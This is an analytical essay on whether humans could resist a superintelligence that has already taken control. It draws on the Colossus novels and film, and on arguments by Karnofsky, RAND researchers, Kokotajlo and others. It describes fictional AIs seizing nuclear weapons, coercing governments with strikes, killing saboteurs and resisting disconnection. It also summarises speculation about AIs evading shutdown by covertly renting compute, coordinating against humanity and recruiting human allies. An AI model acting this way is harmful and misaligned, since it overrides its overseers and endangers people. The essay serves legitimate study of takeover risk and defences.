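# Can humans resist a superintelligence that has already taken control?

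## Colossus and the question it raises

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world, or of its decisive institutions and weapons, against human wishes. Most writing on the subject is about how to prevent one. A smaller and more scattered literature covers what happens afterwards. If a machine far more capable than any person already commanded the missiles, ran the power grid or gave governments their orders, could people still remove it, force terms on it, or at least outlast it?

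The British novelist D. F. Jones imagined one version of that situation in *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent directed for Universal Pictures as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Jones, D F*, he reportedly served as a Royal Navy commander through the Second World War, and the plot centers on a problem a naval officer would recognize: who can give the weapons an order that takes effect, and who can countermand it. The story is a good starting point because its characters keep resisting, trying most of the obvious methods, and Jones works out why each one fails.

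### How a defence computer comes to rule

Charles Forbin, a computer scientist, designs Colossus to control the nuclear missiles of the United States (the "United States of North America" in the novel). The machine sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains and runs on its own reactor. The government wants a deterrent that enemies can't attack and frightened officials can't misuse, so Forbin's team builds it without an off switch. Once the machine starts, "no human being can touch Colossus", a phrase from the novel that Kirkus Reviews quoted in its 1967 review.

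Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a long analysis of the film's technology, finds nearly everything in the plot believable except that people would leave themselves no way to unplug the machine. The objection is fair, though the Cold War setting partly answers it. If a president can switch off the deterrent, an enemy can try to bluff or blackmail the president into doing it.

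Soon after activation, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. Both governments agree. In the film, the two machines go from multiplication tables to calculus in less than an hour, and then to physics that nobody can follow. The magazine Strange Horizons describes their abilities as growing until they eclipse all human knowledge. The two machines soon become, in effect, a single machine that controls both countries' arsenals.

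Colossus controls the missiles and, as Forbin tells reporters in the film, monitors the world's electronic transmissions through more than 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices. It has no army or robots, so it does everything else through people, who obey because it will destroy a city if they refuse. When it wants a Soviet scientist dead, Soviet agents kill him to keep a missile from falling on Moscow. By the end of the film, it broadcasts to the whole planet as the voice of World Control and offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", as quoted in TCM's *The Forbin Project*. In the same speech, it makes a prediction that bears on resistance more than the threat does, which is that people will come to defend its rule out of self-interest because famine, overpopulation and disease will end under it.

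### What the humans try

**Cutting the link.** As a first countermeasure, the American president and the Soviet leader agree to cut the line between Colossus and Guardian, fearing that the machines may be trading military secrets. The governments control the cable and cooperate with each other, but they only assume that a disconnected machine will go back to taking orders. Both machines demand the line back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither will intercept anything until the connection returns.

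In the novel, the leaders give in and the machines destroy both missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but the American one destroys a Siberian oil complex and the town beside it. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the Soviets were already trying to reconnect Guardian by then, so people died because the surrender took too long.

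Cutting the cable worked, and the line stayed dead until the two governments restored it. They did so because they could not accept the destruction that followed, and a second attempt would have brought the same, since both machines still had their missiles. Both governments also lied about what happened, with the Soviets blaming the destroyed town on a meteorite, so only a small circle of officials and scientists knew there was anything to resist.

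In the film, one of Forbin's programmers proposes feeding Colossus a doctored version of an ordinary test program, hoping to overload and disable it. The plan depends on human staff still supplying the machine's input, and on the guess that Colossus will run a familiar-looking program before noticing what is wrong with it. Colossus notices the tampering and has the programmers responsible shot outside their workplace. It orders that the bodies lie there for a day and names the programmers' replacements.

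Colossus needs someone in the programming office but not anyone in particular, so it loses very little by killing two experts who are then replaced. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) describes the same pattern in the novel, where every attempt at sabotage fails and Colossus executes the people it catches. Blake, the mathematician who leads the programming office's efforts there, survives and later returns to the idea of sabotage.

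Forbin's best plan is to disarm the missiles. The reasoning is sound: if all of Colossus's power comes from the missiles, people should target those, and people already service them. In the film, the two governments plan to spend three years replacing the detonation triggers with fakes during maintenance. Colossus then orders both arsenals retargeted at the countries it doesn't yet control. It can launch missiles but can't aim them, so crews must visit the silos, and the conspirators celebrate because it looks like they can finish years early.

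Colossus has been watching throughout. In the film, it lets them carry on, then detonates one missile in each country during its broadcast to the world, killing thousands to punish both governments as a public lesson. In Jones's novel, it detonates the tampered warhead in its silo, then destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile because of what a maintenance crew did.

Even without the surveillance, the number of warheads was a problem for the plan. According to Sci-fi Interfaces, the American stockpile alone peaked at 31,255 warheads a couple of years before the film. Putting dud triggers in nine-tenths of a stockpile that size would leave more than 3,000 live weapons, enough to hold the world hostage. The plan would therefore achieve almost nothing until it was nearly complete, while the risk of discovery would build from the first day. Suppose each swap had an independent one-in-a-thousand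 chance of being discovered. The chance of reaching the thousandth warhead unnoticed would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, and the chance of reaching the five-thousandth would be under 1 percent. Those odds are invented, but a plan that needs thousands of separate secret acts, and succeeds only when nearly all of them are complete, requires an adversary that notices almost nothing.

**Talking in private.** All of this planning requires people to talk without being overheard. Forbin first arranges a secret meeting with Guardian's designer (Kupri in the novel, Kuprin in the film). In the film, Colossus finds out, orders Forbin home, and has Kuprin killed as redundant. In the novel, Kupri is beheaded for "anti-machine activities".

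The second channel is cleverer. Colossus now watches Forbin constantly, so he and a colleague, Cleo Markham, pretend to be lovers, and he persuades the machine that humans need regular sex and privacy for it. Dellinger notes that this works because the machine cannot understand the subject. In the film, Forbin claims that he needs every night, Colossus asks what he requires rather than what he wants, and they settle on four nights a week.

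The bedroom seems to have stayed private. Neither version's story depends on Colossus overhearing the couple, and for some time Markham carries messages between Forbin and the others. This privacy let the conspirators make a plan, but it didn't help much because somebody still had to open a warhead or type in a program where Colossus was watching. In the film, it had ordered cameras and microphones installed throughout the programming centre and in the missile silos.

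### How the sequel lets people win

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* says the film ends with the machines in charge and likely to stay that way. Jones's first novel ends almost as darkly. Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and Forbin answers "Never!", but the book's last word is "Never?" Eight years later, Jones wrote a sequel in which the humans win.

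*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) begins five years into the machine's rule. A larger successor on the Isle of Wight has abolished war and poverty. A growing Sect worships it, secret police protect it, and the penalty for plotting against it is decapitation. Forbin accepts this and runs the machine's staff. But Cleo, his partner in the sham affair and now his wife, leads the Fellowship with Blake. This underground group aims to destroy Colossus but, after five years, has no means of doing so.

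Then the Martians, who worry that Colossus may extend its rule to their planet, send a radio message asking for a circuit diagram of one of its input terminals and a sample of the material that people feed into it. Blake, by now Director of Input, can get both. The Sect arrests Cleo, and Colossus sends her to a camp on Tahiti for one of its experiments on human emotion. Her arrest brings Forbin into the plot. He travels in disguise to Newfoundland and then to Central Park, where he receives a mathematical problem that no human can understand. Blake feeds it to Colossus, which starts to make mistakes in conversation, tries to warn Forbin about a threat from space, and breaks down.

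This is the overload plan again, using the same point of access and the same man. The humans contribute access, couriers and courage, all of which they had the first time. They had lacked a weapon that would work on a mind so much better than theirs, and it took another such mind to make one. According to Hachette Australia's blurb for *Colossus and the Crab*, the third novel (1977), Forbin decided to turn off his machine "but could not do it alone".

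Within hours of the victory, Blake tries to seize power by threatening the world's capitals with automated warships, and the Martians turn out to be on their way to take half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill about a quarter of humanity. Colossus had been preparing to meet this threat. In the third book, Forbin and Blake conspire to switch the original Colossus back on. Forbin takes command of old-fashioned battleships and destroys the Martian oxygen collector with their guns, which the Martians have underestimated. This is the only time in the trilogy that people beat a superior intelligence by their own efforts, and Forbin dies doing it. Colossus then negotiates a gentler oxygen scheme and stays on as humanity's guardian until people have learned enough to protect themselves. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the sequels dilute the first book's warning. They also change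 the question from whether people can get rid of such a ruler to whether they would be safe without it.

### The terms of the question

The non-fictional argument has its own vocabulary, and Colossus makes a convenient specimen for most of it.

A *superintelligence* is an AI system, or a group of them, that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Colossus qualifies in physics and strategy, but less clearly in psychology, since it has to ask Forbin about sex and years later is still running cruel experiments to learn what emotion is. An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend. Colossus fits this definition less neatly, because its job was to prevent war, but its makers wanted it to do that as a deterrent, not by governing people. A *rogue AI* is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend,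 whether or not it has taken over. Colossus goes rogue when it fires on Siberia to get its telephone line back, some time before it claims power over humans.

The *capability gap* is how far the AI exceeds humans in planning, science, persuasion, speed and numbers. It is separate from how many weapons or factories the AI holds, and the film shows why the distinction matters. Sci-fi Interfaces complains that the characters talk about the machine's intelligence but the audience hardly sees any. One early example of its supposed brilliance is switching to a backup when a satellite loses power, which is ordinary automation. Without the missiles, the film's Colossus would just be a clever machine inside a mountain. If it kept the missiles but its intelligence were replaced with a crude rule that launched one whenever somebody cut a cable, the surrender over the link would go much the same way.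 The story is therefore fairly good at showing what control of the weapons does, but weak on whether a machine that began with no weapons could win through a wide enough capability gap. Most people who write about takeover worry more about that second possibility.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Colossus does little to gain this advantage, because the Americans hand over their arsenal at a public ceremony and the merger with Guardian brings the Soviet one.

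A ruler's power over people depends partly on what it still needs from them. A *dependent ruler* is an AI in control that still needs human labour for its power, chips, repairs or supplies. A *self-sufficient ruler* can maintain and expand its physical base without that labour. Colossus has its own reactor, so nobody can cut off its electricity, but it depends on people for almost everything else. They service and aim its missiles, feed it data, install its cameras and build it a voice to its specifications. It also orders them to build a bigger machine, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film. By the third novel it is operating construction equipment itself, which is a step towards self-sufficiency.

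Forbin's group uses this dependence only as cover for putting a man with a screwdriver next to a warhead. They never try to use it as leverage by having the crews refuse to work. An older story shows how such dependence can harm a ruler who overlooks it. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave science fiction the word "robot", the artificial workers kill nearly all of humanity and then find that no one left alive knows how to make more robots.

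### What counts as resisting

Defiance comes cheap in these books. Forbin says "Never!", and an artist in the second novel gives his life trying to save the *Mona Lisa* from one of the machine's experiments. Both are admirable and neither troubles Colossus. *Meaningful resistance* is action with a real chance of achieving at least one of three results, which come in descending grades:

- Removal: people end the AI's rule, by destroying it, disabling it or taking back what it rules with.
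- Lasting concessions: the AI stays in control, but people win terms from it that it goes on keeping.
- Survival with prospects: people win nothing yet, but a population stays alive and free enough to try later.

By this standard, humans in the first novel fail at the top two grades and partly succeed at the lowest. Billions of people are alive at the end, and five years later some of them are still organising. But little of that is their own achievement. Colossus was built to prevent war, so it wants people alive and at peace, which is why the Fellowship has members and Blake has a job near the input terminal. Under a ruler with no use for people and no instructions about them, there might be no Fellowship for the Martians to rescue.

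The lowest grade also requires that people be free enough to try, a condition that is easy to overlook. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots ordered to guard men from harm forbid every activity with the slightest risk, and use medicine to make anyone who objects happy. Everybody survives, but nobody is left who could want to resist. In Harlan Ellison's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), by contrast, someone does resist. A mad computer keeps five people alive to torture them, and one of them takes it by surprise and kills the other four out of mercy. He thwarts the computer, but his act can't help any later attempt because there won't be one.

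Timing matters as much as the grade of success. Preventing a takeover, fighting one that is under way and resisting one that is complete are different problems, and the tools available at one stage may not exist at the next. Before activation, Forbin's team could have built an off switch or kept humans in control of launches, at no risk to anybody. During the dispute over the link, the two governments still had their armed forces and physical possession of the cable, and neither machine had yet shown that it would fire. After the broadcast, the only option left was sabotage by people whom Colossus was watching.

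The boundaries can be hard to see at the time. In the film, the President announces his own disarmament as a triumph, calling Colossus "the perfect defense system". The government gives Colossus control of the missiles before anyone thinks of fighting for them, so there is no battle over them.

### Stories as evidence

In many popular takeover stories, by contrast, people fight the machines for years with a fair hope of winning. *The Terminator* (1984) starts from nearly the same premise as *Colossus*: a defence computer, Skynet, gets control of the weapons and turns on its makers. Skynet immediately launches a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt down the survivors. They organise under John Connor and defeat Skynet after decades of fighting, which is why it sends an assassin back through time.

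The contrast is partly due to how the two machines use their missiles. Skynet destroys people's cities on the first day, which leaves the survivors little reason to obey. Colossus fires only a few missiles and keeps the rest, so people everywhere still have something to lose. But the larger reason is that the writers wanted different endings. Bostrom uses the term "good-story bias" for the general tendency to think a scenario likelier than it is because it makes a good plot, and a quick, total defeat makes a poor one.

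Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made the fuller argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He criticized people who answer a question about AI by bringing up a film. Few of them believe the film happened, but they still use it as the starting point from which everyone then adjusts, when only evidence should set that point. A novelist must pick one outcome and describe it vividly, even where a forecaster would have to leave the question open. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true.

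The warning applies to *Colossus* as much as to *The Terminator*. Four countermeasures fail in the first novel and the film because Jones and his adapters decided they should, so those failures aren't evidence about whether real countermeasures would work. Jones brought in the Martians because he had written a ruler too strong for his human characters to beat, which doesn't mean that real people would need outside help. A few of the story's considerations can be checked without relying on its outcome, such as how little a half-disarmed arsenal helps and how much a threat depends on the other side still having something to lose.

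## Whether a large gap in ability decides the contest

In the film, Colossus rules because it holds the missiles. Many writers on takeover make a stronger claim: with a wide enough capability gap, the machine gets the missiles too, along with whatever else it needs, and nothing people try can stop it. If they are right, people who have already lost control have no better chance than people who are about to lose it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

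1. Better decisions give power to whoever makes them.
2. A superintelligence would make better decisions than people in every field that matters in a conflict.
3. People could not offset that lead with numbers, weapons or a stronger starting position.
4. So people would lose, even if nobody can say in advance how.

### Chimpanzees and grandmasters

AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, part of an introduction for newcomers, gives a short version of the argument. It defines intelligence as any trait that goes into making effective decisions, so the premise that better decisions bring power is nearly true by definition. It first compares us with chimpanzees, arguing that if all of them united against us, we would win even though they are physically stronger, and even if they matched us in number.

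The other comparison is with chess. An amateur about to play Magnus Carlsen can predict that he'll win but not which moves he'll make, because anyone who could reliably predict his moves would be as good as he is. Likewise, the conclusion that people would lose to a superintelligence doesn't depend on predicting its winning plan, which nobody can do.

An unarmed person in a cage with an adult chimpanzee is in serious danger. Humans dominate chimpanzees with rifles, fences, vehicles and governments, which took thousands of years to build up. The chimpanzee comparison therefore supports the claim that intelligence wins once it has produced equipment and organisation, but it leaves open how long a newcomer would need to produce them. That uncertainty is some comfort before a takeover, but very little afterwards because the AI already has the equipment.

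The chess comparison applies only when there is a large and complex space of strategies to search, as AISafety.info acknowledges. Carlsen has no edge at tic-tac-toe. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses three games to show how much room there is to improve on human skill. Tic-tac-toe has none, because even children learn to force a draw. In chess, the best machine has outplayed the best human since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces, however clever they are.

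Greater intelligence helps with some parts of a conflict much more than others. It helps a lot in finding a flaw in an enemy's software, but not in breaking through a brick wall with bare hands. What a frightened crowd will do in the next ten minutes may be too unpredictable for it to help much. AISafety.info says the real world is "plenty complex", which is surely true of the world as a whole but not of every situation in it.

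The argument can also work with a weaker second premise. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that strong superiority in one or two dimensions may be enough, because groups of humans have repeatedly exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning. Colossus is a fair example, since it kept control despite its ignorance of sex.

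### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AI systems could defeat humanity without superior intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI systems that can do everything a person working remotely at a computer can do, and nothing more. He assumes that they coordinate against humanity for some reason, and thinks they could win because there would be so many of them.

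His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it afterwards. He took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that forecast the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the brain. Training the first human-level system would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing one by the other gives

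10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years.

The computers that trained the system could afterwards run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky compared this number with the world's working-age population, which he put at about 5 billion, and with the active and reserve forces of the United States, which the copies would outnumber by more than a hundred to one. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and work on fitting more copies onto the same machines, until there were billions.

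This 2022 figure rests on two guesses about a machine that nobody had built, assumed to arrive around 2036. He also set the running cost at a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. The result is a ratio, so a tenfold error in either input changes it tenfold, to 3 billion or to 30 million, which is still larger than any army.

Readers found other weaknesses in the essay when Cold Takes reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One asked how a developer that had spent 99 percent of its budget on training would pay to run all these copies. Karnofsky answered that a system that had proved itself would attract at least as much money again. Another reader pointed out that a system that must keep learning on the job might cost much more to run than one that had finished training. A third asked why AIs built for different purposes should act together, when even a small difference in goals might split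 them. Karnofsky left that question outside the essay's scope, saying only that similar methods of development would make shared goals and cooperation reasonably likely. That is a large assumption, because without it the 300 million copies could divide into factions.

Karnofsky also considers the obvious countermeasure, switching off the servers. He expects the AIs to acquire property that is safe from shutdown, by recruiting or threatening people to rent it for them, or by faking ordinary work on a company's machines while using them for something else. He calls this part "necessarily speculative". But a ruler that has completed a takeover is already past this stage, and could then use its many copies to watch the population. Human occupiers have always had too few people to watch everybody. East Germany's secret police, an extreme case, had about one full-time employee for every 180 citizens.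 Three hundred million copies would be one for every 27 people on Earth.

### What a rating gap is worth

Chess players have put numbers on the idea that the better player wins. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player 400 points weaker scores 1/11, or about 9 percent. At 800 points the figure is 1/101, about 1 percent, and at 1,200 it is about one in a thousand. The score never reaches zero, but it falls tenfold with every 400 points.

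If a resistance movement had a 1 percent chance of success at each attempt, and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would give it a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). This is a good reason to value survival even when people win nothing else. It is also a reason to expect a competent ruler to keep attempts from being independent and to limit their number, as the fictional computer Colossus did by shooting the programmers after their first try.

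Chess ratings predict results for games that start with equal material. Players have long evened up unequal games by having the stronger one start without a piece. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon won a six-game rapid match 5–1 against the engine Komodo, which started each game without a knight. Smerdon was rated around 2,500 and Komodo somewhere near 3,400, though human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable. A gap of 900 points implies an expected score of about half a percent for the weaker player. Smerdon scored 83 percent, which the rating formula predicts for a player about 280 points stronger than his opponent. On that small sample, the knight was worth nearly 1,200 points, more than the difference between a grandmaster and an ordinary club player.

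Engines have since become better at playing with missing pieces. The volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero have trained versions of it to play humans from a material disadvantage by setting problems that humans tend to get wrong. Without a knight, these versions beat grandmasters in most fast games. Without a rook, they are competitive with masters, and even without a queen they beat many good amateurs. Longer games help the human, and a grandmaster with an extra queen and an hour to think should win nearly every time. Superior skill can therefore make up for lost material, sometimes a lot of it, but only up to a point. The player who is ahead usually tries to exchange pieces and keep the position simple, because a simple position is closer to tic-tac-toe and gives the more skilled player fewer chances to use that skill.

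Before a takeover, people control almost all the resources, including armies, mines, power stations and the labor of eight billion people, while the AI has whatever it can reach through a network connection. This looks much more like a game in which the stronger player starts with a handicap than an even one. Comparing intelligence is therefore not enough to show that people can't offset the AI's lead, and that premise needs a separate argument.

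After a takeover, the handicap may favour the AI instead. If it controls the weapons and the power grid, humans are like a weaker chess player who also starts without a queen, and no chess result suggests that such a player can win. Humans are most likely to keep what the AI can't seize without harming itself, above all their labour if the AI still needs it.

Chess also leaves out hidden information, unreliable forces and luck, all of which could help the weaker side. In a real conflict, conspirators can hide, and soldiers and machines don't always do what they are told. Weaker players win far more often at backgammon, which uses dice, than at chess. How much an intelligence gap matters in a real conflict therefore depends partly on how much luck affects the outcome, and on whether the more intelligent side can eliminate that luck.

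### Where more thinking stops helping

Intelligence can certainly exceed the human level. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to a theoretical endpoint, Universal AI. One of them, Marcus Hutter, formalised such an ideal agent decades ago, but no computer could run it exactly. A mind well short of that ideal might still be far more capable than people, and whether people could resist it depends on which problems would stay hard for it.

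In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until prediction fails. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger calculated how fast this happens in an idealised game where the player wants to keep the ball bouncing between three round bumpers on a flat, frictionless table.

Suppose the ball arrives a small distance db to one side of where the player aimed it. Because the bumper is curved, the ball strikes it at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles that error. The error then widens as the ball travels to the next bumper. If the bumpers have radius R and stand at least L apart, the new error is at least (2L/R) × db. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce.

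If the player's initial aiming error is only the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one or miss it. Aiming more precisely wouldn't help any intelligence, whatever its equipment, because quantum mechanics then makes the ball's speed less certain.

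Greater precision helps only a little. An aim accurate to a tenth of a millimetre fails on the fourth bounce, and one a million times more accurate, to the width of an atom, fails on the twelfth. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, made a similar point about forecasting in general. He wrote that beyond some horizon, more computing power stops helping because uncertainty dominates.

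Pinball players nevertheless differ enormously in skill. Heninger explains that professionals keep out of the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and shooting it up a ramp that brings it back to them. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's *The Power of Intelligence*, the essay that introduced his investigation, took this as a reply to the whole argument, because intelligence can act on the world as well as predict it. For example, people who can't forecast the weather a month ahead can still build roofs. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that an argument from chaos risks ruling out successful human planning too, since humans live in the same unpredictable world. Chaos would limit a superintelligence only if it left nothing to find beyond what humans have already found. The same essay points out that control can make a system predictable. A double pendulum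 swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright.

These replies seem right, especially when applied to a ruler. A government that can't predict a riot can still impose a curfew. An AI that controls the streets, the phones and the food supply can keep people in the predictable situations in the table, which an AI still planning its takeover from a data centre can't do.

Heninger and Johnson note that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in principle. They conclude that this would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. As they acknowledge, it is unsettled how much the chaos in neurons affects behaviour. But rulers can usually rely on averages. An insurer doesn't know which drivers will crash this year but knows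 roughly how many will, and a ruler deciding where to send its forces needs a similar estimate.

Chaos helps people more when they use it deliberately. Another of their readers observed that an agent can make itself nearly unpredictable by basing its decisions on good randomness that its opponent can't influence. A courier who chooses each night's route by rolling dice gives the ruler no habit to learn, though a ruler with cameras on every corner could still track the courier.

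Some knowledge comes only from experiments that take time, however fast the thinker. If a drug's effects take two years to appear, even a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human must wait two years to observe them. A superintelligence could reduce such delays by choosing better experiments, running many at once and replacing some with simulations, but it couldn't eliminate them. The remaining delay would matter most to an AI that had to win quickly and in secret. An AI that already has control can wait, so the delay helps people only if they use the time.

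**Computation.** For many problems, the work required seems to grow very rapidly as the problem gets larger. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and with 30 there are more than 10^30. Some methods are faster than checking every route, but nobody has found one that stays fast for every large case, and most experts doubt that any exists.

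*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that results about the limits of computation have no practical bearing on what an AI could do, because they concern methods guaranteed to solve every instance of a general problem. Delivery companies plan good routes without solving the general routing problem. An AI hunting for rebels or planning a campaign could also make do with a good answer.

Cryptography is an important exception, because the defender can choose the hardest possible instance of a problem. That makes it the most promising place to look for something that intelligence can't overcome.

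### Hiding a message from a superintelligence

Discussions of AI risk often assume that nothing people build could restrain a superintelligence. *Option control*, an essay about limiting what an AI can do, sets out a strong form of this view, in which only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from having a decisive strategic advantage. Jones wrote the novel *The Fall of Colossus* as if this were true, and his human characters need help from Martians to defeat the computer that rules them.

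In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, a summary of their report for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that a large gap in ability does not decide the contest. They treat the AI as a security engineer treats any other attacker. The engineer begins with *primitives*, which are basic facts of mathematics or physics that a defence can rely on. *Protocols* combine the primitives, and *practices* keep the protocols usable by people. A *threat model* states exactly what the attacker can do. They are betting that some primitives will hold however intelligent the attacker becomes.

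They illustrate it with Alice, who wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan that wants to read it. As they credit AIvan with more and more ability, Alice and Bob add defences:

1. AIvan can break into computers and find stored keys, so Alice and Bob keep their keys offline.
2. In case it can still pick up stray signals from their equipment, they put the equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.
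3. If AIvan has a quantum computer, which could break much of today's encryption, they change to "post-quantum" methods designed to resist one.
4. Finally, they suppose that AIvan can overcome even these, perhaps with physics that no human knows. Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a list of random letters, the same length as the message, that only the sender and receiver have. Alice numbers the alphabet from 0 to 25 and adds each letter of the pad to the matching letter of her message, starting again from 0 when she passes 25. Bob subtracts the pad to get the message back. Suppose AIvan intercepts the letters QXVBN. If the pad was EXEZG, the message is MARCH. If it was QIETC, the message is APRIL. For every five-letter word, there is a pad that turns QXVBN into that word. Alice chose her pad at random, so every pad is equally likely, and AIvan learns only the length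 of the message. A faster computer can't help, because the missing information isn't in the letters. This holds only if the pad is truly random, stays secret and is never reused.

AIvan could still target Alice or Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe people as *side channels*, routes around a protocol, and argue that an AI can't count on persuading them and risks exposure when it tries. Defenders can make this approach harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret among them. If AIvan needed to win over five guardians and had an even chance with each, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time. That figure assumes the five outcomes are independent, but a threat that works on one guardian may well work on the other four.

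Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim that layers of defence make an attack slower, harder and more likely to be detected, which gives people a chance to respond. They don't claim that any of this makes a system invulnerable.

The main difficulty is scale. Alice and Bob have to protect only one message, which they send when they choose, whereas a country has to protect power stations, waterworks, laboratories, weapons and the people who run them from an attacker who chooses where to strike. If each of 500 sites independently had a 99 percent chance of holding out, the chance that all of them held out would be under 1 percent. Many of the proposed measures have also failed against human opponents. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. A power grid also can't be locked away like a message, because it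 has to take instructions continuously. The one-time pad therefore shows that a superintelligence could not defeat every human defence, but it is much weaker evidence that people could defend everything they need.

The hypothesis also concerns a world where people still control the systems they are protecting. After a takeover, the limits of mathematics and physics protect the superintelligence instead, and a safeguard strong enough to keep out a superintelligence would also keep out a human like Forbin. The superintelligence can encrypt its orders to the missiles, and no human codebreaker will forge one. It can also require several independent approvals for any important action, none of them from a human.

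People would still have the one-time pad, which takes only dice, paper and a private meeting to hand over the copies. With it, two conspirators could exchange messages that even the most capable ruler could not decipher. The pad would not hide the fact that they were writing, and the ruler could punish anyone caught with a page of random letters. Like Forbin and Markham, they would also have to carry out their plans where the ruler could see them.

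### Conquest by small forces

The comparison with handicap chess suggests that people's enormous lead in resources might protect them, at least until they lose it. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, looks at cases in which a lead like that failed to protect the people who had it. Kokotajlo was responding to the view that an AI would need godlike powers to take over because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

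Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, in a region whose dominant empire had several million people. He reached the capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. After a revolt drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses, they came back with a much larger force and took the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and he too seized the emperor and gave orders through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had around a thousand soldiers and fought states that sometimes had more cannons than he did, but by 1513 he had captured enough ports to carry out a plan to control Indian Ocean trade.

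Kokotajlo thinks technology explains part of this, but the invaders' advantage in weapons was modest. He suggests the rest was strategic and diplomatic skill that came from experience. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, whereas the Incas had never heard of him. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a process of getting people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. One reader compared it to an epidemic. Once the invader's advantage passes some threshold, how far the conquest goes depends mainly on how much there is to conquer. If that is right, the exact size of the capability gap matters less than whether it is large enough to start the process.

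The obvious objection is that the conquistadors' forces weren't small. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, who had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. In the comments on Kokotajlo's follow-up, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, a critic argued that Cortés and Pizarro brought down new and very unpopular empires by relying on local allies. The Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who were already fragmented and had no single centre to capture. The critic added that the Portuguese held little more than ports and achieved nothing of note in Japan. Kokotajlo replies that winning allies was how the conquest worked, and that an AI could win human allies too. This answers the objection, but it also changes the lesson, because the force that beat the Aztecs was a coalition made up mostly of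 their neighbours.

The other objection, raised by some of Kokotajlo's critics, is that disease explains the conquests better than weapons or cunning. Smallpox and other Old World infections killed a huge share of the people of the Americas, who had no immunity. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had ruled through the emperor for months. It also killed many of Cortés's allies. Kokotajlo put the chance that Cortés would have won without the disease at more than 10 percent, and possibly more than 50, a wide range based on one long nineteenth-century history. Pizarro's success is harder to separate from disease, because a plague had struck the Inca empire and helped start the civil war he found when he arrived.

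In all three cases, humans beat other humans. The conquerors' advantage lay in experience and equipment, which the other side could acquire. The Aztecs learned about cannons and cavalry within a couple of years, while suffering terrible losses, though they never mastered the pikes that might have stopped the horses. People facing a superintelligence could learn its habits too, but they couldn't learn to think as well as it does. The cases are good evidence that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes take over a much larger society. They are little help in estimating how often this happens, because Kokotajlo looked for successes.

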